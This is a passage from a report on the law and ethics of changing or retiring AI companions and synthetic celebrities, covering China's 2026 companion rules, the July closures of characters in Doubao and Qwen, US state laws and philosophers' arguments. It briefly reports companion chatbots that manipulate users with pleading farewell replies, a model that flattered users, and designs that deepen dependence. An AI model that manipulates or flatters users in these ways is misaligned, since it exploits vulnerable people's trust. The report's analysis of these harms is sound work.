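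The rest of the rules on dependence apply to users of every age. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Under Article 10, they may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or get them addicted. Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, by contrast, would leave it to adults to switch off features that encourage excessive use.

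Article 19 is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can test for compliance by typing goodbye. When a user asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider has to stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving. The rule closely fits the pleading replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded in companion apps, including the promise of "one more thing".

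Dependence is harder to test for. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) notes that the same comfort may be harmless for one person and lead to dependency in another, and that the safety assessment the rules require has no separate item for emotional dependence. A survey of 612 users of companion apps in mainland China, described in The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*, found that people who used the apps more often were more attached to them, and that the more attached users were less lonely. Respondents described themselves and answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether the apps relieved their loneliness.

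The rules also identify vulnerable people mainly by age and give special protection to minors and the elderly. 董 and 汪 (2026), of Xiamen University, propose considering users' mental state too, and adding a list of examples to the general definition so that companies know whether it covers them.

### What must an owner do when a character changes or closes?

Article 10 requires providers to set safety requirements for every stage of a service, including upgrades and termination. It also requires them to be able to protect users' mental health. Together, these rules could help users who are attached to a character, and planning for the distress a closure could cause would be a sensible way to comply. But the article doesn't require a company to keep a character's manner the same.

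Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a service, adds a function, or uses new technology that causes a major change to the service. A new model that gave every character a different temperament might count as a major change, while a new filter or an edited prompt might not. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users needs an assessment regardless. The provider sends the report to the provincial internet regulator, not to users. The report covers matters such as training data, crisis response, time spent on the service and complaint handling, but not whether users will still recognise the character.

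The Measures may therefore cause companies to change a character's personality without regulating the change. A company that finds its character too clingy has to make it less so, and can do that overnight. Luka's 2023 change to Replika upset people partly because it came without warning, and the Measures would not have required a warning.

Under Article 20, a provider that is going to stop a service must tell users in advance, or publish an announcement promptly if advance notice is impossible. The article sets no minimum notice period, so a few days would apparently be enough. None of the 32 articles deals with refunds.

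Article 13 requires providers to watch for users in extreme distress, respond with calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This duty applies while the company is providing the service. When a company shuts down a companion, it loses the conversations in which it might have noticed that a user was in trouble.

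If no other law provides a penalty, regulators can warn a company that breaks the rules, order it to correct the problem by a deadline and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, Article 30 lets them order it to stop the service and pay a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and does harm. Even the highest fine is under $30,000, less than the list price of one long advertising video with Fang Taozi. A large company would fear the order to stop the service more than the fine, but that order would also take the character away from the users the rules are meant to protect.

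### The closures of July 2026

Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao are general AI assistants, run by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Each had a feature with which users could create a character by describing its background and personality, and in some cases its voice. Many users based theirs on celebrities, game characters, former partners or dead relatives. The Next Web gives these dates for the closures:

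| Service | What closed | Date | What happened to old chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Section for user-made characters | 30 June | Not reported |
| Qwen | Human-like and user-made characters | 10 July | Users lost access at closure |
| Miaoshi, an app from NetEase Cloud Music | The whole app | 14 July | Not reported |
| Doubao | User-made characters | 15 July | Users could read them until 15 October |

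Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* dates Qwen's closure to 15 July. According to The Next Web, the company shut its wider agent services that day. If 15 July is right for both Doubao and Qwen, their users had about ten days' notice. If Qwen shut down its characters on 10 July, its users had about five days.

Nobody has published the number of people affected. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, but most of those users may never have made a character. ByteDance's last count, from 2024, was more than 8 million characters on Doubao, which then had 26 million monthly users.

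The accounts of individual users resemble those from the Replika and GPT-4o cases. Fu (2026) reports in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* that Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. She never got to say goodbye. A postgraduate student in Kunming, also surnamed Li, told Sixth Tone that the loss felt like a breakup. Her companion was Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, and she had once talked to him for more than five hours a day. On the last day, they went over shared memories, such as watching fireworks, and she told him she would find him again. She then tried to recreate him on other platforms but was disappointed each time.

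A few users gave reasons both for and against the rules. A woman surnamed Chen built a character from her ex-boyfriend's personality and recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that she had become addicted and that the character made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights and paid to recreate the character elsewhere. She would gladly pay Doubao to bring it back. Some parents whose small children used companions heavily were relieved, according to Just Security.

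These interviews show that people who knew they were talking to software, some of whom understood the reasons for the rules, were still badly hurt by the way their characters were shut down. Li in Kunming accepted that the company had business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown but objected to its bluntness. Like the forum posts about Replika, the interviews cannot show whether users were better off with their characters.

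Users complained online, deleted the apps in protest and urged one another to call the authorities and the companies. Fu reports a common suspicion that the government wanted women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children, but there is no direct evidence for this. The rules' stated aims are safety and protecting users' rights.

### What did the law order, and what did the companies choose?

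Article 14 of the Measures forbids virtual partners and relatives only for minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other emotional AI services. The Measures do not order anyone to shut down companions for adults, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly.

Dedicated companion apps kept running after the rules took effect on 15 July. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to its own companion app, Maoxiang, and MiniMax's Xingye also stayed open. On 13 July, the games studio miHoYo released an AI companion called Olivia Lin, a piano student who writes letters, and it had 100,000 downloads within a day.

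The companies had understandable reasons to close the feature in their general assistants. Keeping it would have meant identifying which users were minors, building a restricted mode for them, watching for signs of crisis, issuing reminders and filing an assessment. A company that removes the characters can argue that the rest of its assistant is exempt under Article 2, and Just Security found that all three companies reached roughly this conclusion. It also describes a familiar pattern in China, where regulators issue a broad rule first and the details emerge as they signal what they want and platforms adjust. The companies may therefore have had less freedom than the text of the rules suggests.

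The companies could have warned users earlier, since the rules had been public for almost three months when the closure notices appeared in early July. A Doubao user in Tianjin, surnamed Tang, had read about the rules in May and worried, but assumed that Doubao's characters would survive. If ByteDance had told its users in May that it was considering closure, they would have had two months to prepare instead of ten days.

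The companies also limited what users could keep. Sixth Tone describes Doubao's three months as a grace period for moving characters to Maoxiang. The Next Web says users had only a read-only archive during that time and had to build a new character from scratch. The two accounts are partly compatible. Users could copy over a character's description or old messages, but its memory did not transfer because the two apps' servers were not connected. Tang tried Maoxiang and gave up, complaining about advertisements and that the AI easily slipped out of character.

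The Measures did not prevent a better transfer. Article 16 generally forbids companies to share users' conversations with third parties unless the user clearly consents, and ByteDance owns both Doubao and Maoxiang. The move may still have suited ByteDance, since Maoxiang sells a subscription for 25 yuan a month and its monthly users had fallen from more than 6 million to about 3.9 million by June. There is no evidence that this was the reason for the closure.

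The move also did not clearly give children the protection the rules call for. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, still said only that the app "may" require age verification. Its mode for minors offered just four characters, all teachers or tutors, but users or their guardians generally had to turn the mode on.

### Could users take their chats with them?

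Article 16 of the measures requires providers to offer options to copy and delete interaction data, and it lets users copy their chat records. This contradicts The Next Web's statement that the measures give users no right to take their data with them. The Next Web also wrote that people wanted the transcripts but could not have them. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* (2026) classes the article as a user right. China's general data protection law has given people a right to copy their personal data since 2021.

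The complaint is still partly justified because the right is narrow. It covers the conversations but not the model or the instructions that shaped the character's answers. Article 16 does not require a format that another app can read or say how long a company must keep the chats after closing a service. ByteDance told Doubao users to take screenshots or export the text, which may have satisfied the article, even though one user complained that there was no easy way to export a long history.

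Tencent closed Yuanbao's characters before Article 16 took effect, and so did Alibaba with Qwen's if The Next Web's date is correct. Users who lost their chats in those closures would have had to rely on the older law. Doubao's users had the new right from the first day of the archive, but those who had read that they had no right to their chats may not have known to ask for them.

Even a complete transcript would not have satisfied most of the people reporters interviewed. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that users want to preserve a relationship and the sense of being remembered. She thinks platforms should give them ways to mourn, save memories and move characters elsewhere. Li in Kunming kept screenshots of her daily chats and used a text-to-speech program to save Scaramouche's voice, but still felt something inside her was missing.

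### The draft rules on digital virtual humans

The Interim Measures leave out characters played by people, but a second set of Chinese rules would cover them. On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services. According to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), the draft defines a digital virtual human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance, has features such as a voice or personality, and is "driven by real humans or computation". This includes figures driven by motion capture, such as VTubers.

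In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, the lawyer Huang Chunlin includes cartoon figures among the types that the draft covers, though one could argue that a cartoon avatar doesn't simulate human appearance. The draft would probably cover a VTuber who appears as a girl with a shark's tail, but might not cover one who appears simply as a shark.

According to Duan and colleagues, the Interim Measures cover how an AI interacts with people, while the draft covers the identity under which a virtual figure appears. Most of the draft's provisions therefore concern labels and the rights of real people.

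- A label containing the words "digital human" would have to stay visible on the display throughout.
- Nobody could use a person's sensitive data, such as a face scan, to build a digital human without that person's separate consent.
- Protection against misuse would extend to well-known stage names, pen names and online names.
- Digital humans could not offer virtual intimate relationships to anyone under 18, as GDN Online also reported.

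The "digital human" label would work oddly for VTubers, because a VTuber is a character with an actress behind it. Viewers who see the label beside Fang Taozi learn that no actress is there.

The consent rule matters more for the survival of a persona. If the person on whom a digital human is modelled withdraws consent, the owner has to deregister the figure, according to Duan and colleagues. This would rarely help a VTuber's performer to close down her old character, because the avatar is usually an artist's drawing that isn't based on her face. But if the agency had trained a voice generator on her streams, it might have to retire the character that used the generator, however many fans that character had. Putting her consent before the fans' wishes seems right, since the voice is hers, but they would lose the character at short notice. Huang advises companies to settle in advance how long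 consent lasts and what happens to the figure, the data and old recordings if it ends.

Deregistration is also a penalty. According to CTILS, a service provider that finds a significant risk would have to suspend or end the service at once, deregister the figure and eliminate the effects. If regulators decided that eliminating the effects included removing old videos, fans would lose those too. The fines are the same as in the Interim Measures.

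It's less clear who would have these duties for a VTuber. The draft divides responsibility among technical suppliers, service providers, people who use the service to publish content, and the platforms that carry it. Chen Bing (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, writes in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* that the principle is to hold whoever actually controls the figure ultimately responsible. The studio controls Yuri, but a VTuber's performer and agency share control.

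The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, according to 环球网's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*. None of the chapters is about changing or retiring a persona, and the lawyers who have analysed the draft do not mention any duty to warn fans. If an agency replaced a performer and kept the avatar, as Unlimited did with the Game Club Project, it would have to keep the label on screen but apparently would not have to disclose the change.

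The rules are not yet final. The consultation closed on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). On 5 August, Chen Bing was still urging the government to put the draft into effect soon, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The regulator could still add a rule on notice, for which Article 20 of the Interim Measures would be an obvious model.

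### American laws on companion chatbots

American states have made narrower rules. Just Security describes four of the laws:

| State and law | Main duties of the companion's operator |
|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Disclose the AI where a reasonable person might take it for human; have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; remind known minors to take a break every three hours; guard minors against sexually explicit material |
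| New York, S3008C | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts; refer users to crisis services; remind them that they are talking to a computer |
| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225 (both from 1 January 2027) | Act against suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation; avoid certain manipulative tactics with minors |

The manipulative tactics in the last row include reward loops, which encourage constant use, and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. Some of the companion apps' farewell replies would therefore be illegal in Oregon and Washington if sent to a child. Adults have no comparable protection, and no American law resembles China's general ban on inducing dependence.

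None of the duties in the table concerns changing or ending a character. A company could comply with all four laws and still abruptly replace a companion's personality or close the service. Its users would have to rely on consumer law, with the limits already described.

The laws also give companies reasons to make such changes. An operator that worries about self-harm or sexual content may add a stricter filter that changes companions for adults too, as happened at Replika. Court cases have the same effect. According to Duan and colleagues, the judge in a federal case in Florida against Character.AI refused at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as automatically protected speech, and let claims about the app's design proceed. OpenAI now places users it identifies as likely under 18 in a version of ChatGPT that restricts romantic roleplay. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager,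 that adult may lose a companion's affection without knowing why.

These changes may save lives, and an operator should not have to give weeks of notice before adding a filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide. But most changes are less urgent. A state could allow immediate safety fixes, require the operator to explain them afterwards, and require advance notice of all other changes.

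Just Security argues that the United States should go further and regulate emotional dependency as a risk in its own right, for adults as well as children and preferably at the federal level. It does not recommend copying China's system, which it criticises for pushing platforms into blunt decisions. The July closures suggest that an American law would also need to protect people who are already dependent when a service ends. If the law makes companies responsible for dependence, their cheapest way to comply may be to remove the character from these users. The law would therefore need to require a minimum period of notice and a usable copy of the chats.

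Federal regulators are not close to adopting either rule. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry using its 6(b) power to demand information. It asked firms including OpenAI and Meta how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, limit children's use of them and the harm they do to children, and inform users and parents of the risks. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

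## What does an owner owe fans beyond the law?

An owner can obey every law described so far and still treat fans badly. Suppose an agency announces on Monday that a character will disappear on Friday, refunds the unused days of fan club fees, and deletes ten years of videos. The agency may have no further legal duty to fans, but many people would think it had wronged them. Whether it did depends on what it led fans to expect, how much it encouraged their attachment, and how much the character mattered to them. On this question, philosophers have written mostly about companion apps, so only part of their reasoning applies to synthetic celebrities.

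### Promises and reliance

Owners rarely state outright that a persona will last, but an obligation can arise without an explicit promise:

1. Someone who deliberately leads other people to expect something, knowing they will rely on it, has an obligation to them.
2. Some owners deliberately lead people to expect a lasting friendship or partnership with a persona.
3. Those owners must either make the expectation reasonable or stop encouraging it.

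Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, takes the first step of the argument from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and illustrates it with a financial adviser who, over several months, wins a client's trust and hears about her fears and her family. The adviser cannot then drop her on the grounds that nobody formally promised anything. If the adviser's firm wrote the script, including the techniques for building intimacy, the firm is responsible too, because it knew what the script would do and profited from it.

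There is good evidence for the second step in the case of companion apps. *Rights against erasure*, the law firm Hausfeld's summary of a paper by Giulia Trojano, notes that companies promote companions as lifelong partners while keeping the power to alter or delete them. Lott and Hasselberger quote customer testimonials that were on Replika's website in January 2025, including one that compares the companion to a close personal friend. Luka was therefore still marketing Replika as a friend nearly two years after the update that made many users feel they had lost a friend.

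Luka could point to its terms of service, but Lange replies that people form their expectations from how the character treats them every day. A financial adviser who behaves like a trusted confidant cannot cancel the resulting duty with a disclaimer in the contract. This reply is convincing against small print, but less so against a warning that users see often and understand.

VTuber agencies promise much less, and fans have seen enough graduations to know that performers leave. A specific announcement can still create an obligation. Pajiba's *What Do Creators Owe Their Fans* argues that creators generally owe fans nothing, but accepts that announcing a six-book series implies a promise. Similarly, an agency that advertises a character's autumn tour implies that the character will still be active then.

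A character's own statements are harder to judge. When Yuri told a concert audience that an AI could go on singing for ever, few people would have taken this as a commitment from the studio. A companion that tells one lonely user every night that it will always be there comes much closer to making one. Lange thinks a company should either be willing to stand behind such a line or design the character not to use it, but does not think the company has to keep the relationship going for ever.

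### Dependence that the owner created

Imagine a companion app that tells every new user it will close in two years. It has promised nothing permanent, but by the closing date some users will rely on their characters anyway. The company's responsibility to them has a different basis:

1. Someone who makes another person vulnerable, and gains from it, owes that person more care than a bystander does.
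2. Some owners design personas to make people attached, and earn more from people who are.
3. Those owners owe their users particular care when they change or withdraw the persona.

Lange compares the company with a doctor. Doctors owe patients a duty of loyalty even though the patients are usually ill before they meet. A companion company helps create its users' vulnerability by giving the character a memory, a warm manner and a habit of inviting confidences, so Lange concludes that its duty is stronger than the doctor's.

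Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, argues that companies profit as users become more attached. One of Bhat's examples is CarynAI, a chatbot copy of the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie that charged a dollar a minute to talk to an AI "girlfriend". It sold private conversation to people who were often already her fans, combining the two businesses this report has mostly treated separately.

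But owners do not create all of the dependence. Bhat notes that users of Character.AI often choose fictional or public figures they have loved for years, and many people are lonely before they download the app. An owner's responsibility should therefore depend on how much it contributed. Lange applies a weaker version of the duty to general assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers know that people use them as companions and allow it.

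Lange also makes the more ambitious claim that a companion's design can be wrong even if the company never makes a harmful change. The company can rewrite the character at any time, and the user cannot hold the company to account within the conversation. Lange considers it wrong to design a companion that invites the trust of a personal relationship while the company keeps this power, unless there are strong enough reasons for the design. Lange compares the situation to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano secretly supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane. Roxane could complain to Christian about the words, but he did not write them. A Replika user who asked the character why it had turned cold was in much the same position.

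This seems too strong. It implies that a company that ran a companion well for 30 years would still have wronged every contented user who understood the arrangement. The company's power is a good reason to put checks on it, but a company can have that power without abusing it. Lange allows one exception, for a companion that runs on the user's own computer under the user's control.

The argument is also weaker for celebrities. Lange exempts novels because readers do not have a long two-way exchange with the characters, and Fang Taozi's clips do not offer one either. VTubers do answer viewers, but their performers have personalities that the agency did not write. Lange makes a similar point about nannies, whose employers can set their duties or dismiss them but cannot rewrite their temperament. An agency gets closer to the power that worries Lange if it puts a new performer behind an existing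 avatar, as Unlimited did with the Game Club Project.

### Losing something worth having

Even if an owner promised nothing and did little to encourage attachment, fans can argue from the value of what they lose:

1. Nobody should destroy what other people reasonably value without a good reason.
2. Fans reasonably value their bond with a persona.
3. An owner should not end that bond without a good reason.

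Philosophers disagree about whether friendships with AI are valuable. Lange cites Shannon Vallor's view that AI is a mirror with nobody on the other side, and Sparrow and Brown's view that AI companions hide the social causes of isolation. *Can we be friends with AI?* (Munn and Weijers, 2023) examines the arguments against the value of such friendships and finds that none gives a reason in principle to oppose them.

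Archer and Robb, in *Ethics of Parasocial Relationships*, defend the value of one-sided attachment to human celebrities. They argue that a relationship is personal if someone cares about a particular individual and not just about the service. A customer who would be equally happy with any bartender has no personal relationship with the one serving them. Most fans of the VTuber Gawr Gura would not have accepted a different shark character in her place, so their attachment to her was personal in this sense.

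Fans' loss can matter even without a real friendship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk that a company will stop supporting a companion to which people have become attached. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, people in Japan held mourning ceremonies for them. In 2013 the games company Electronic Arts closed *Pet Society*, and players who were still looking after their virtual pets protested online. Neither could talk like a modern chatbot, so people evidently grieve for much simpler companions.

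Fans' bond with a synthetic celebrity has value, but that is a weak reason to make the owner keep the character going. A café owner can close because the rent has gone up or because they are tired, even if regular customers love the place. The bond is a stronger reason to preserve something that would cost the owner very little to keep, such as an archive of old videos.

Knox and colleagues also offer a useful test for whether an ending has harmed someone. They compare the person's situation with two alternatives, one in which the companion never existed and one in which the company designed it more responsibly. A user might be glad to have known a companion for three years and still have been harmed by its sudden closure, if a better-planned closure would have hurt less.

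### The death of Sherlock Holmes

The obvious objection to all three arguments is that authors have always been free to change or kill their characters. Arthur Conan Doyle killed Sherlock Holmes in "The Final Problem" in December 1893. He had written 24 stories and two novels about Holmes and wanted to focus on work he thought more important. According to Stanford University's *The Case of the Resurrected Detective* (2006), he later called the killing "justifiable homicide in self-defense", because Holmes would otherwise have killed him.

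Readers objected when Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes. One letter to him began "You Brute!", and the *Manchester Courier* said that he must "resuscitate his hero" unless he had something better to write, according to the John H Watson Society's *On December 13th… The Memoirs of Sherlock Holmes*. But the story that people wore black armbands, which Stanford University repeats, is probably false. Alistair Duncan, who has written several books about Conan Doyle, writes in *Fallen Holmes & black armbands* (2013) that there is no evidence for it from the time. Much of the press barely reacted, and some regional newspapers seemed relieved.

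Even if all of London had worn mourning armbands for Holmes, it is hard to see how Conan Doyle could have owed readers more stories. They had paid for complete stories and received them, and nearly all of them knew that Holmes was fictional. A duty to continue would have forced Conan Doyle to spend his working life on a character he was tired of, and fiction would be duller if authors could kill only unpopular characters. Amazing Stories' *Authors Don't (Usually) Owe Fans Writing* takes the same view of readers who demand sequels, with a few exceptions. The philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds, discussing the anger at *Game of Thrones*, draws on Stanley Cavell's idea that artworks can mean something to us in the way people do. That helps to explain why audiences feel betrayed, but it does not entitle them to a different ending.

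Publishers eventually persuaded Conan Doyle to write about Sherlock Holmes again by offering him more money than he had ever received for his writing. He wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in 1901 and brought Holmes back in new stories from 1903.

This objection defeats any general duty to keep a celebrity going. Fang Fei may drop Fang Taozi to make something else, as Conan Doyle did with Holmes. But for two reasons, it doesn't excuse everything an owner might do.

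The freedom to stop creating does not include a right to take away what fans already have. Conan Doyle stopped writing about Holmes, but anyone could still reread the old stories in 1894. When hololive hid Rushia's videos, or Qwen's users lost their chats, fans lost what already existed as well as the prospect of more.

Second, people defend an author's freedom because writing is personal work, and nobody should have to write against their will. A company that switches to a cheaper model is making a business decision. It may be entitled to make that decision, but it cannot justify it by appealing to artistic freedom.

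### Does it matter that fans knew?

Most fans know that a company or a writer made the character. Lange thinks the owner still has an obligation to them, because the design encourages people to feel and act as though the relationship will continue, whatever they believe about the software. This is only partly convincing, because adults often enjoy things they know are artificial, and it is condescending to treat them as victims whenever they become attached.

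The objection is also incomplete, because knowing that a character is artificial doesn't tell a fan when or why the owner will change it. Doubao's users, for example, knew that their companions were software but had only days to prepare for losing them. Fans who know that a persona is artificial can still complain that the owner gave them no warning.

### The performer's freedom to leave

Fans of a VTuber also have obligations. Archer and Robb argue that fans wrong a celebrity when they pressure them to keep the same public identity. Their main example is Taylor Swift, who became famous as a polite country singer and faced a backlash from right-wing fans when she opposed a Republican candidate in 2018. Fans did not have to agree with her or remain fans, but they owed her what philosophers call recognition respect, which here means accepting that she was entitled to present herself as someone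 with political opinions.

An agency cannot owe fans a performance that only another person can give. Fans may be sad that a performer is leaving, but they should not try to make her stay.

Archer and Robb add that celebrities share responsibility for the image they create. Paris Hilton complained that people saw her as a "ditsy blond", but she had deliberately presented herself that way, so fans were not to blame for believing it until she told them otherwise. Likewise, VTuber fans cannot respect a performer's wish to change if the agency does not let the performer mention it.

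The freedom to leave belongs to the performer, so it protects Gura's decision to graduate but does not justify an agency dismissing a performer and giving the character to someone else. An AI character has no performer to hold this freedom. However, Weijers (2025) argues in *Captive friends* that an AI companion should be able to end its relationship with a user after trying to solve problems between them and giving a warning, partly because a companion that can never leave may be bad for the user's own character.

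### When the change protects some fans

A strict duty to preserve personas could also keep harmful ones in place. Under such a duty, OpenAI could not have corrected a model that flattered users, and Luka could not have removed sexual messages that reached children. The duty might deter small companies from creating personas. Some deterrence would be welcome if it stopped companies from selling lifelong partners they could not support. But if only careless companies stayed in business, lonely people who benefit from companions would lose out.

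Lange's version avoids the first problem because other considerations can outweigh the duty. A company that has to make an urgent safety change still owes users an explanation and whatever help it can give, just as someone who breaks a promise because of an emergency should still apologise.

The hardest cases are changes meant to protect the same fans they upset most, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that losing a companion becomes traumatic when companies cut people off without helping them through the change or letting them end the relationship in their own way. The study's preliminary search of five Reddit forums found more than 80,000 posts about endings with AI companions. The study does not treat these relationships as harmful in themselves, and expresses the hope that companions can help people form closer relationships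 with other people.

Dependence gives an owner reason to keep a character running, because the most dependent users will suffer most if it disappears. It also gives the owner reason to help them need the character less, because every further month may deepen the dependence. A reasonable model for doing both is how a doctor should treat a patient who depends on a sedative, reducing the dose gradually and with the patient's agreement rather than stopping it overnight or renewing it indefinitely. The comparison is imperfect, since research has not shown that attachment to a chatbot is a clinical disorder.

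People can also want something while wishing they didn't. Knox and colleagues distinguish between what someone wants now and what they want themselves to want, as when a smoker asks for a cigarette but hopes to quit. Chen felt addicted to the copy of her ex-boyfriend on Doubao, yet she would still pay to have it back. A company that considers only her willingness to pay would overlook her feeling of addiction.

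Knox and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that companions could have natural endings. Some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized virtual pets of the 1990s, died if children neglected them, which upset the children. Others grew up, found a partner and left. An AI companion might similarly become more independent over time or reach the end of its story. But a company that secretly made a companion more distant would be treating its users much as Luka did in 2023, even if its intentions were better. Users would have to know about the ending and, if they are adults, choose it.

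Adult users should normally decide how close the relationship is. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) supports this by recommending that developers let users control how intense their interactions are and avoid encouraging excessive dependence. The owner may act without users' agreement to protect children or to stop a character from encouraging suicide or violence. Where it can, it should limit the change to the people at risk, which Luka did not do in 2023.

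Owners are poor judges of their own motives because they can profit from keeping dependent users or save money by removing them, and can easily describe either decision as concern for users' welfare. Lange therefore proposes an independent review of updates that affect established relationships, and a separation between these decisions and the company's commercial interests, similar to the rules for financial advisers. Reviewers would need evidence about which users were at risk, or they would only be approving the company's account.

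The owner of a synthetic celebrity usually cannot protect one fan by changing a character that everyone watches. It can protect individual fans only where it deals with them individually, such as in private chats, paid messages and offers sent to particular people.

### Care in how an owner acts, and limits on what it may do

The three arguments support different duties. Some cover only how an owner carries out a decision, while others rule out the decision itself.

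| Reason for the duty | Care in how the owner acts | Limit on what the owner may do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner led fans to expect something | Explain honestly why the expectation will not be met | Do not sell permanence without a plan to provide it |
| The owner created dependence | Warn people and help them adjust | Do not deepen the dependence, or exploit it, for profit |
| Fans lose something they value | Keep what costs little to keep | Do not destroy it for no good reason |

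**Retiring** a synthetic celebrity creates mostly duties of care toward fans. Munn and Weijers (2021), in *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends*, compare the closure of a chatbot to a corporation killing someone's best friend. Yet they ask companies only to warn users of the risks, give reasonable notice of closures and major changes, and tell people where to find support for grief. They would like companies to do this voluntarily, with legislation if that fails. Their model is product stewardship law, which makes manufacturers responsible for a product's environmental impact throughout its life.

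Knox and colleagues go further and suggest insurance that would pay to keep the servers running, or contracts that oblige a company to release its code. Such measures would suit a company that sells lifelong companionship, since it would have to pay for what it advertises, but they would be excessive for a VTuber agency that has promised only next month's streams.

**Retuning** also mainly requires care, as long as the owner's reason is proportionate to the harm. A modest saving on computing costs is a poor reason to make thousands of companions act coldly, particularly if the company encouraged people to confide in them. A celebrity's owner has more freedom because fans have less private history with the character and can still watch the old recordings if the owner leaves them online.

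The arguments support the firmest limits on how owners make money from fans. In late 2020 Luka moved some Replika features behind a paywall, and many users found that their companions no longer gave them virtual hugs. Luka said this was an unintended side effect, and Munn and Weijers do not claim otherwise. A company that did it on purpose would be encouraging people to rely on a character's affection and then charging them to get it back. Warning users first would not make that acceptable, because the warning would also be a sales pitch.

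## How can a persona be changed or retired with the least harm?

Owners can soften a change to a persona or its retirement by giving notice, explaining the decision, holding a farewell, letting people keep their records, keeping the old version running, helping users move, refunding unused time, leaving an archive online, or handing the persona to somebody else. Owners of AI companions often do very little. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected, they judged that 20 came without adequate warning and that in 22 the company offered no practical help. Safety concerns or outside rules played a part in 15 of the 30 cases, and some of those were urgent. The other 15 were purely commercial or technical decisions, which usually leave time to plan.

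### Notice and reasons

Notice gives people time to say goodbye, save what they want and stop spending. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in an experiment called *No Time to Say Goodbye*. According to Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended than when it stopped suddenly, particularly if they were strongly attached. The experiment concerned the end of an interaction, so it doesn't show how much notice people need after two years with the same character.

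The evidence from real services is weaker. Do and colleagues analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the disruptions. Poor communication was not associated with a larger immediate rise in any kind of distress they measured. Over the next two weeks, the odds of depressive language grew about 1.4 per cent a day faster where communication had been poor, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true difference could be zero. The researchers scored communication only as adequate or inadequate, so the results cannot show whether three months' notice is better than a week's.

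Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, gave its users about a week's notice. Some used the time to organise digital funerals, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot*. But the notice did not prevent grief. The researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users around the closure, and most described a complicated loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death.

An owner can reduce confusion about what has happened to a character by explaining which part has changed (the model, the filter or the memory), why, and whether the change is permanent. In the Reddit posts that *"Death" of a Chatbot* examines, users who blamed the platform often believed that their real companion was still there, trapped behind new restrictions, and looked for ways to free it.

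When a VTuber retires, the explanation should also protect the performer. Horipro, the talent agency that is closing the VTuber project Nextopia, blamed its own shortcomings and said the performers had done nothing wrong. Sometimes an agency can't give the full reason because it involves a performer's health or a private dispute. In that case, saying that the reason is private is better than inventing one, as BABYQUEEN's owner did.

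### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model. When it did so in February 2026, users got about two weeks' notice. OpenAI could argue that this was plenty for a model that very few people still chose. Someone who thought of GPT-4o as a partner would probably disagree, and the promise was too vague to show who was right. A promise of at least 90 days' notice would have been easy to check.

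Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a more specific commitment in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and without them nobody can run it again. There is no public sign that Anthropic has broken the promise, though outsiders cannot inspect its storage.

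Preserving a persona's model weights makes its return possible but does not give users access in the meantime. The owner would also have to keep the instructions, filters and stored memory. A promise to preserve all this depends on the company's survival, so it offers little protection if a small studio goes bankrupt.

### Making an ending clear

*"Death" of a Chatbot*, by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, looks most closely at why some endings are harder than others. The researchers collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums, including those for Character.AI and Replika, of which 307,717 still had readable text. An AI model picked out 86,551 that seemed to describe an ending, whether caused by a company's decision, the user's own choice or an accident such as losing a phone. The researchers then read about 800 posts over six rounds and grouped them by theme, stopping when two rounds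 in a row produced nothing new.

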